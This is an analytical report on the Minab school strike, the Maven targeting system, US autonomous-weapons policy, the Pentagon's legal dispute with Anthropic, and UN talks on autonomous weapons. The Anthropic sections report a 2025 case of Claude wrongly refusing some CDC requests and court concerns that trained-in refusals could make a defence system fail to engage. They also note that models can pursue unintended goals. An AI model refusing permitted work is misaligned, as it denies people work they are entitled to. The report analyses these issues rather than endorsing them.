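The Maven Smart System shows such detections on one screen with other intelligence. Its sources include satellite pictures, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, according to Military Times, which puts Palantir's contract at $1.3 billion. Bloomberg's main investigation of the Minab strike, also published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports that the system has more than 150 data inputs.

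Image-recognition programs mark possible targets in the pictures, and planners can add targets from existing lists. The system then helps rank the targets and match them with weapons. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor article, it can take into account the fuel and munitions a strike would need. Planners click and drag to assemble the strike in minutes, a task that used to take hours or days.

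The ranking method is not public, but an invented formula shows how a wrong label could pass through one:

score = importance of the target × confidence in its label

A naval headquarters with an importance of 9 and a confidence of 95% scores 8.55, while a radar station with an importance of 6 and a confidence of 90% scores 5.4. If the headquarters has become a school, it still scores 8.55, because the formula does not include a check of the building's current use. An analyst who doubted the label and cut the confidence to 30% would lower the score to 2.7, putting the building below the radar station. Matching the target with a weapon would not expose the mistake either, since the same weapon can destroy a two-storey office or a two-storey school.

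### Claude's part and Maven's accuracy

Maven also uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, whose contract dispute with the Pentagon became public shortly before the war. Reports differ on Claude's role. Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents. The New York Times (2026) says it helps intelligence officers identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Military Times says it ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

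Summarizing documents and drafting justifications for strikes carry different risks. An officer can check a summary against the original document, but a lawyer who starts from a finished justification has read the case for attacking before beginning the review. None of these reports shows that Claude proposed the school as a target.

The best-known measurements of Maven's accuracy are Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Palantir may have improved Maven since then.

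A program's confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. In 2021 an Air Force general said a different, experimental targeting program had been right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. A ranking that used such figures would put many wrong targets at the top.

The 60% figure measures how well software recognises objects in pictures. It has little bearing on the Minab strike, because the school was already on a list of known sites.

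### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite pictures examined by The New York Times show that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers next to it disappeared, and the building gained three entrances for the public, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. The school also had its own website.

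An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official targeting database, according to an earlier Bloomberg report that ran in the Los Angeles Times as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Other staff reviewed the building several times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database.

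That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people often enter its data by hand. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said MIDB was "unable to meet current needs". Its replacement is years behind schedule.

Before the war, the Defense Intelligence Agency passed Central Command a record that still labelled the building a military target. Officers at Central Command used that record to create the strike coordinates. They were supposed to check older records against newer pictures, but the targeting staff were using seven-year-old imagery.

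The staff also had a warning that the information was old. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, summarises a CNN report that the Pentagon's targeting software displayed alerts when a target needed checking again, and that commanders set these alerts aside because they wanted to move quickly. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first. That order is sensible for keeping track of where targets are, since launchers can move, but a building's use can change while its coordinates stay the same.

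Another safeguard was *target vetting*, in which officials look at new pictures and settle disagreements about what a target is. The Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine makes this step optional. One former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a war. Central Command reviewed its targets before the attack, but it is unclear whether that review included formal vetting. Even if it did, the vetting staff might have missed the 2019 remark unless they had access to the unconnected tool.

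Central Command also had a team that studied the risk to civilians, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut it from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the site.

### The strike and the number of dead

The attack came on a Saturday morning, the start of the Iranian school week. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) says it happened in the first few hours of the war, as parents were hurrying to the school. According to Bloomberg, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds. Other missiles struck the naval base next door.

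Reported counts of the dead range from 168 to 182. In March, Iranian officials gave a total of at least 175, according to The New York Times and Human Rights Watch (2026). The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, cited a reported 168 dead that month, including pupils, teachers and other staff, in a statement from his office (OHCHR, 2026). Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The number 168 is the total in one count and the number of children in another, so somebody may have confused the two.

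In April, Minab's prosecutor gave a lower final toll of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists the dead as 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a clinic technician. Bloomberg reported nearly 200 dead in June, but in September it reported more than 150, including at least 123 children.

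The prosecutor's count is probably the most reliable because it is itemised and came after the confusion of the first days, but the prosecutor is an official of a country at war with the United States. Human Rights Watch matched some of the reported names with details on body bags and caskets, which supports part of the record but does not confirm any total.

### Old data, disconnected systems and too much trust

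The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. An Air Force general from outside Central Command submitted the findings in April, and the command kept them for further review. Central Command also held off on ordering the detailed intelligence assessment that normally follows a notable strike, according to Cohen's sources. A U.S. official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace that assessment. In October, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that Hegseth's advisers wanted to delay publication until after the elections. On 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote, O'Connor (2026) wrote in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the findings were still unpublished.

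President Donald Trump first blamed Iran and later said that it might never be possible to say what happened. But by 11 March, officials had told The New York Times that investigators held the United States responsible. Most of the dispute since then has been about why the military made the mistake.

In his article of 18 March, Albergotti attributed the error to human analysts. Former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign told him that the analysts had missed the changes in the satellite pictures or failed to add the school to the database. Officials also told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

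A similar error occurred in 1999, before Maven existed. The CIA used outdated maps and gave the military the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, so American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Such errors don't require AI, but AI could make them more likely or harder to stop.

Bloomberg's June report put more of the blame on the disconnected databases. At least one analyst had noticed the change, so carelessness by individual analysts can't be the whole explanation. The military had faced the same problem elsewhere. Some of its target records for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old, and an effort begun in 2017 to update records on several thousand North Korean targets took more than a year. Commanders preparing for war at short notice could not expect to fix such a database in a few days.

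Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told Bloomberg that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. His criticism is fair even if the database was unreliable, because the staff needed to correct only the records they were about to use.

In September, Bloomberg described a longer chain of failures, based on accounts from officials who took part in the inquiry. They cited old intelligence, a rushed timetable, cuts to the civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, though it is unclear why.

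Palantir denied responsibility for the data in Maven or for finding faults in the intelligence, and said there was no evidence that its software had caused the mistake. Its statement and the officials' account can both be true, because software can work as designed while its users rely on it for a check it doesn't perform. Patriot crews had also trusted their system too much, although in that case the software itself produced the wrong label.

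The three explanations are largely compatible. Old data caused the error, disconnected systems allowed it to persist, and nobody corrected it in the last days before the war. The claim about AI has the weakest public support, because it rests on anonymous descriptions of an unpublished report. Those descriptions don't reveal how many people trusted Maven to find old data, or which checks they would otherwise have made. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify existing failures even when it did not create the faulty intelligence. That is plausible at Minab, but without the report it is hard to judge how much difference AI made.

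The effect of the staff cuts is uncertain too. Reviews by civilian-harm teams had become routine and included mapping the civilians and civilian buildings around a target. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that current and former officials thought the dismantled programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. But Bloomberg reported that it was unclear whether a review would have raised questions about this site.

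In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in its strikes on Minab and the town of Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said the failure to verify the school "went beyond negligence". Its report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report, and an administration official said the United States does not target civilians.

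Blaming old data is a weak legal defence. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and the school's website and painted playground suggest that verification was feasible.

### How much the speed mattered

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At exactly 1,000, the average interval was:

24 × 60 × 60 seconds / 1,000 = 86.4 seconds

A single team reviewing the targets at that rate would have 86.4 seconds for each. If 20 teams (a number chosen for illustration) split the work, each would have about 29 minutes per target. That is enough time to compare two satellite pictures or search for a site online, but only if every team works 24 hours a day without a break.

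This calculation is a poor guide to the review of the Minab site because it uses the rate of strikes rather than the rate of review. The naval compound was a "deliberate target", the military's term for one that staff choose and prepare in advance. Albergotti's sources said it had probably been on a list that the United States compiled over decades, and that people would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the attack. No one acted on the analyst's remark for almost seven years, so lack of time on the first day cannot explain why the label was wrong.

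Haste better explains why nobody corrected the label before the strike. The New Indian Express reports that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. If the same 20 teams worked for three days without breaks, each target would get about 86 minutes of one team's time. Officials in the inquiry said the deadline left less time for the work, and CNN's sources said commanders ignored the alerts for "expediency".

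More time would not have helped if every reviewer had used it to read the same record. Suppose that five people check a target and each has a 50% chance of noticing that the label is wrong. If their checks are independent, the chance that all five miss it is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3%

If all five reviewers look at the same seven-year-old picture, they are likely to make the same mistake. If one reviewer has a 50% chance of missing the error, then in the extreme case the chance stays at 50% however many reviewers are added. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military label remained high throughout the targeting process at Minab. Analysts, lawyers and commanders may each have taken the earlier approvals as evidence that the label was correct, although nobody had added new information. One reviewer with a recent photograph could have been more useful than four more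 reviewers looking at the old one.

Speed becomes more dangerous once the prepared targets run out. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about one every four minutes. O'Connor reports that by July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had told Washington that the list was mostly exhausted. Staff have not had years to study the targets they find during a war. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence and that mistakes will follow.

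### Could more AI have caught the error?

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake. A closer comparison of satellite pictures or a simple internet search could have revealed the school, and a scan of Iranian business listings did find it. He says that computer vision can look for changes between pictures, but that reviewers usually request this only after noticing something odd. Reviewers who had no reason to doubt the label would not have requested it.

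Automatically checking every target would remove that problem. The check could compare each set of coordinates with public maps and recent images and send any conflict to a person. The main drawback would be false alarms.

Take an invented list of 1,000 targets, ten of them wrongly labelled. The checking program catches 90% of the wrong labels and mistakenly flags 10% of the correct ones:

wrong labels flagged = 0.90 × 10 = 9

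correct labels flagged = 0.10 × 990 = 99

The staff have 108 targets to examine. At 30 minutes each, this takes 54 hours of work, or less than three hours if 20 teams share it. That is little time to spend to find nine of the ten errors. A false alarm from this checker only delays a strike, whereas one from a Patriot battery or a target-scoring program can kill someone. Using AI to look for reasons not to attack is therefore easier to justify than using it to propose more attacks.

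The check becomes much less useful if it flags too many targets. If it flags half of the correct labels, the staff have 504 cases to review and need more than 12 hours, even with 20 teams. A commander who wants to attack tomorrow may order them to ignore the flags. Something similar may have happened before the war with Iran. Much of the intelligence on the opening targets was more than ten years old, so an alert about old data would have appeared beside many sites. It would have given the staff no particular reason to look at the school.

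This is also the main weakness in Albergotti's argument. An analyst had already noticed the change, and the software had already warned that records were old. Another alert would have helped only if it had been specific, such as "a school operates at this address", and if someone had been required to respond to it before the strike could proceed. An enemy could also try to trigger such alerts by painting a playground beside a barracks, so people would still have to investigate the conflicts the program found.

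Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that unchecked assumptions often cause civilian deaths and that AI can speed up such errors. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm in AI tools, and so don't get them. After the strike, Palantir built a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for anything that should disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. This supports Lewis's point, because it suggests the military could have had such a check before the war, but nobody has published how many errors the function finds or misses.

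Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven now helps analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Staff draw on more public information about the area around a target and follow stricter rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. But Maven still cannot correct the official database. If an analyst finds a school through Maven and nobody changes the original database entry, the next planner who uses it can start with the same wrong label.

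## American policy on autonomous weapons and the dispute with Anthropic

Under Maven, people still make the decision to attack, at least formally. American policy also allows weapons that choose their own targets under certain conditions. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in such weapons. In 2026 two courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon could treat the company as a security risk for refusing.

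### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive defines autonomous weapons, sets standards for their design and testing, and names the officials who must approve them, but it does not ban them.

The directive defines autonomous weapons much as the ICRC does, and includes *operator-supervised* weapons, which have a human on the loop. A *semi-autonomous* weapon, such as a missile that homes in on a tank chosen by its gunner, attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that searches a valley and chooses a tank for itself is autonomous, as is a Patriot battery in automatic mode.

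Both kinds of weapon must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted by NDTV. Nobody has to approve each attack, because a commander can exercise that judgment beforehand by deciding where to send the weapon, for how long and against what targets.

These limits matter a great deal, as an invented example shows. A drone searches 100 square kilometres for missile launchers. The area contains 20 civilian trucks, and the drone mistakes 1% of the trucks it sees for launchers:

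expected attacks on civilian trucks = 0.01 × 20 = 0.2

If the commander sends the same drone over 1,000 square kilometres where trucks are just as common, the expected number rises to two. This decision is much more dangerous, even though the software is no worse.

The word "appropriate" sets no minimum. That flexibility is defensible, because a crew facing a dozen incoming missiles has less time for each decision than a team hunting one launcher. But outsiders would find it hard to prove that anyone had broken the rule. Campaigners want a stronger standard, "meaningful human control".

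Testing must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt to it. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions from an operator. Testing against adaptive opponents is a good requirement, given how easily an adversarial policy beat KataGo, but testers can try only the countermeasures they think of.

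Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and before forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

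- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed drones in the same way
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jammers

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need, though the weapon still needs a legal review.

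Approval covers the weapon as the officials reviewed it. If engineers change the software, or machine learning changes how the weapon operates, they must test it again to check that its safety features still work. The weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets, missions, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially. For example, if officials approved a drone for attacking launchers in a desert, a corrected map display would need testing, while retraining the drone to attack trucks in a city should require a new senior review. Somebody has to judge which changes are substantial, and a program that engineers update every week could change a great deal without any single update seeming large.

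The directive covers weapons, so it does not govern decision-support systems such as Maven. A senior review under the directive would therefore not have examined the outdated record behind the Minab strike.

### The doctrine of April 2026 and the June memorandum

The targeting doctrine of April 2026 anticipates that AI will start actions while humans monitor it. According to NDTV, the doctrine says the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

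The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. It also says that decisions made with AI need clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide any. A Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. This statement is compatible with the doctrine, which describes a possible future and does not approve any particular weapon.

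A presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That deadline passed by the end of September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the update. The rules described above are those of 2023. Tan argued in July that the Pentagon's definitions needed an update but not an overhaul. The reviews, waivers and exemptions matter at least as much as the definitions, because the Pentagon could let more weapons skip senior review without changing any definition.

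### Project Agincourt

The Pentagon is also reorganising to buy and use far more unmanned weapons. In July, Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single office for unmanned systems. On 30 September, Hegseth told that office to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027, under the name Project Agincourt. The office can recommend how to divide money among the services and test a faster way of buying equipment, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site.

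The command does not exist yet. President Donald Trump can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress, but the Senate must confirm its four-star commander, and the budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. A bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would create a similar command with more limited buying powers.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memorandum of 30 November sets the next deadlines. The project's leaders plan to consult Congress by the end of December and send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January. If Congress does not pass the legislation, they expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

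"Autonomous" has a broader meaning in the command's name than in the directive, under which a drone whose pilot picks each target is unmanned but not an autonomous weapon. The published plans do not remove the senior review, but pressure on it may grow because the Army alone wants to speed up autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems for use by fiscal year 2028. Each new weapon that selects its own targets will need realistic tests, which take time that the project's leaders are trying to save.

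### How the dispute with Anthropic began

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the history, most of it undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users could do things that ordinary customers could not, including offensive cyber operations, but the terms always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

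In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns understandable but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, he might declare it a *supply chain risk*, a label for suppliers that could endanger government systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin noted that these threats were contradictory, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

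Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, although the Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and six days later the company sued in two courts.

### Is Claude reliable enough?

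Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. Language models can pursue goals their developers did not intend or repeat errors from their training data, and when a model acts alone, nobody may be there to notice. In the simulated nuclear crises, models often answered the same question differently when researchers repeated it, which supports this worry. This is a strong reason not to let a model choose whom to kill, but a weaker reason to keep it out of other parts of an autonomous weapon, such as software that summarises the weather.

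A contractual ban would give more protection where the Pentagon's senior review of a weapon was weak or absent. The Pentagon could answer that its directive already requires realistic tests, which an unreliable weapon should fail. But Anthropic knows its model's faults better than most customers do, and the officials who judge the tests can also waive the senior review.

A model's unpredictability can also be an argument against its supplier. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the government still had a concern even without its heated rhetoric: "The model is unpredictable." Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) notes that AI models in general are unpredictable. Anthropic concluded from this that Claude should not control weapons, while the government concluded that Claude might fail when the military needed it. Both conclusions are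 sound, but the second also applies to the models of Anthropic's competitors.

### Who decides

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and a commander may have no time to discuss a contract during a battle. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted different terms.

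A contract restriction is usually closer to a condition of sale than to a veto, because the buyer knows about it beforehand and can refuse the deal. The Pentagon's best evidence for a real veto is a statement by Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic. He said its leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If so, a company executive might have had to decide during an operation whether to grant one. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage rules.

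Agreeing to "all lawful uses" also protects a supplier less than it may seem to. The law does not forbid autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, so a company that agrees to all lawful uses today also agrees to uses that a later policy may permit. Anthropic made a similar argument about surveillance, saying that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. The obvious reply is that Congress should change the law. Until it does, limits depend on the government's restraint or the supplier's terms, and neither is a good substitute for legislation.

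### Could a supplier disrupt an operation?

In March Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. This was the Pentagon's most serious charge, but the part about models already deployed failed in court. Once the military has installed a version of Claude, Anthropic can't see what users type, change the model or switch it off. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that the government had backed away from its claim of "backdoor" access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

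There remained the possibility that Anthropic would train restrictions into a future version before delivering it. Government lawyers said it might do this secretly. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version, but tests can miss rare refusals. Suppose that a model wrongly refuses one military request in 10,000. The chance that 1,000 test requests reveal no refusals is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 = 90%

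The concern is real, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own product. The government relied on two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Later an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on a conservative news site, press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the record contained no evidence that the company had tried to stop it.

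The incidents give a buyer some reason to ask for assurances. But they are weak evidence of a plan to disrupt operations, particularly since Michael was still negotiating with Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Why two statutes gave two results

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. On 25 September a panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

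The two courts were applying different definitions of a supply chain risk:

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
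| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: upheld |

Lin read Section 3252 as a law against hidden attacks. Congress passed it in 2010 for fear that enemies would slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms, and Lin held that a supplier does not become an adversary by being stubborn. By her reasoning, the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not call the company a saboteur for wanting different terms.

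The 2018 law has no word like "adversary", so the appeals court could accept that reading of Section 3252 and still rule the other way. The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word takes its meaning from the preceding words, "sabotage" and "maliciously", just as a sign that bans "knives, guns and other objects" doesn't ban umbrellas. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority replied that "manipulate" need not imply a bad motive, and that the law is about what a supplier does to a product, not why. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so on this reading it manipulates Claude. Katsas added that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

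The majority also worried about what might happen in combat. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage". This seems to contradict Lin, who described the restrictions on military use as purely contractual and said Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means. The two statements are consistent if Lin meant the model already in service and Katsas meant the next one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) supports this reading. It reports that the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

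The parties also disputed whether the Pentagon could have done something less drastic. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said it could have stopped buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That would have dealt with direct purchases, but Claude also reached the military inside other companies' products, including Maven, and the government said ordinary purchasing rules would not address that. Lin replied that existing rules cover some subcontractors and that nobody had explained why they were inadequate. She also found that the wrong official had made the required risk assessment: Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. In Washington, the government's lawyer said the Pentagon had needed to act quickly, and the majority accepted the designation.

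### The disagreement about free speech

The courts also disagreed about the Constitution, so the different statutes don't fully explain their disagreement. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Hegseth first threatened the designation after newspapers had reported the dispute, and the government acted the day after Amodei published a statement refusing its terms. In his memorandum, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown.

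The appeals court concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views. The memorandum also gives this account some support, because Michael listed the restrictive terms before he mentioned the press, so it probably shows mixed motives. Under the rule Lin applied, once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have taken the same steps anyway, and she found that it had not done so. Government lawyers had also said that Anthropic might alter its model whatever the contract allowed. If that was the real fear, accepting the term would not have removed it, so the refusal is a less convincing explanation for the exclusion.

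The courts were also judging somewhat different acts. Lin's case included Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban. Such broad measures look more like punishment than a decision to keep one product out of military systems.

Lin held that due process required the government to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. The appeals court thought it was enough that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and let it contest the decision afterwards.

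### Henderson's dissent

Henderson argued that Congress passed the 2018 law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Her objection is serious because every large AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. If such training counts as manipulation, the first part of the definition covers all of these companies, and the main remaining limits on the government are the requirements that the risk be significant, exclusion be necessary and no milder measure be reasonably available. Those requirements constrain the government only if judges examine them closely. In April the same court refused to suspend the designation because it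 did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

The wording of the statute gives the majority a fair answer. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, eight years after it wrote "an adversary" in the older law, and it attached "maliciously" to only one of the listed actions. A court that required a bad motive for the others would arguably be amending the law, which is Congress's job. The majority probably has the stronger argument about the text, though Henderson is probably closer to what Congress was trying to prevent.

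### After the rulings

The Pentagon can now bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on Pentagon contracts. Lin's ruling still blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A company that sells radios to the Army could therefore use Claude to write its advertisements, but not to design the radios under its Army contract.

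On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It was still waiting for a decision in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and a rehearing could end in the same result.

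### The terms other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that agreement as "safety theater". He runs a rival company and wrote the memo during the dispute, so it is poor evidence of what OpenAI's contract permits. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Some of those suppliers' employees evidently shared Anthropic's concerns, since OpenAI and Google staff, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting the company.

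Judging by Hegseth's January order, the terms differ mainly on whether a supplier's AI may be used in an autonomous weapon that the Pentagon has approved. Other suppliers that sign the standard wording allow this, along with any other lawful use, unless their contracts add an exception. Anthropic's terms would have forbidden it.

A safety layer could still limit what a model does under such a contract. A layer of software that blocks certain requests would work immediately, whereas Anthropic's ban depended on the Pentagon keeping a promise that the company could not check. But the software could also block the wrong request during an operation, which is what the appeals court feared from Claude. Under the majority's definition, a supplier that builds such a layer is also manipulating its product, so the Pentagon could try to designate the supplier a supply chain risk if it came to regard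 the layer as a danger.

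## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's directive and its contracts with AI companies govern only American forces. Governments have discussed international limits on autonomous weapons at United Nations talks in Geneva since 2014. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years on the subject, without deciding whether the result will be binding. Some armies already use nearly autonomous weapons, and outsiders often can't tell how autonomous they are.

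### Drones in Ukraine and Libya

Pilots in Ukraine steer small attack drones by radio, and jamming can break the link before a drone arrives. Some drones therefore carry software that keeps following a target after the link is lost. Roughly, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, the software looks for the same object in each new picture, and the drone steers towards it. A person has chosen the target, but once the link is lost nobody can call off the attack, even if the vehicle turns out to be carrying prisoners.

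Drone makers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator while a person still decides whether to strike, according to *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна. This is a forecast by companies that sell drones, and it doesn't show who decides at the front today. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far people took part in a particular attack. For example, a video of a drone hitting a truck doesn't show whether a pilot or a program chose the truck.

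The definition also affects claims about how common autonomous weapons are. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says they already exist and are spreading fast. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports activists as saying that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflict zones but are not widely used. These descriptions can both be right, because the ICRC's definition also covers older weapons such as landmines.

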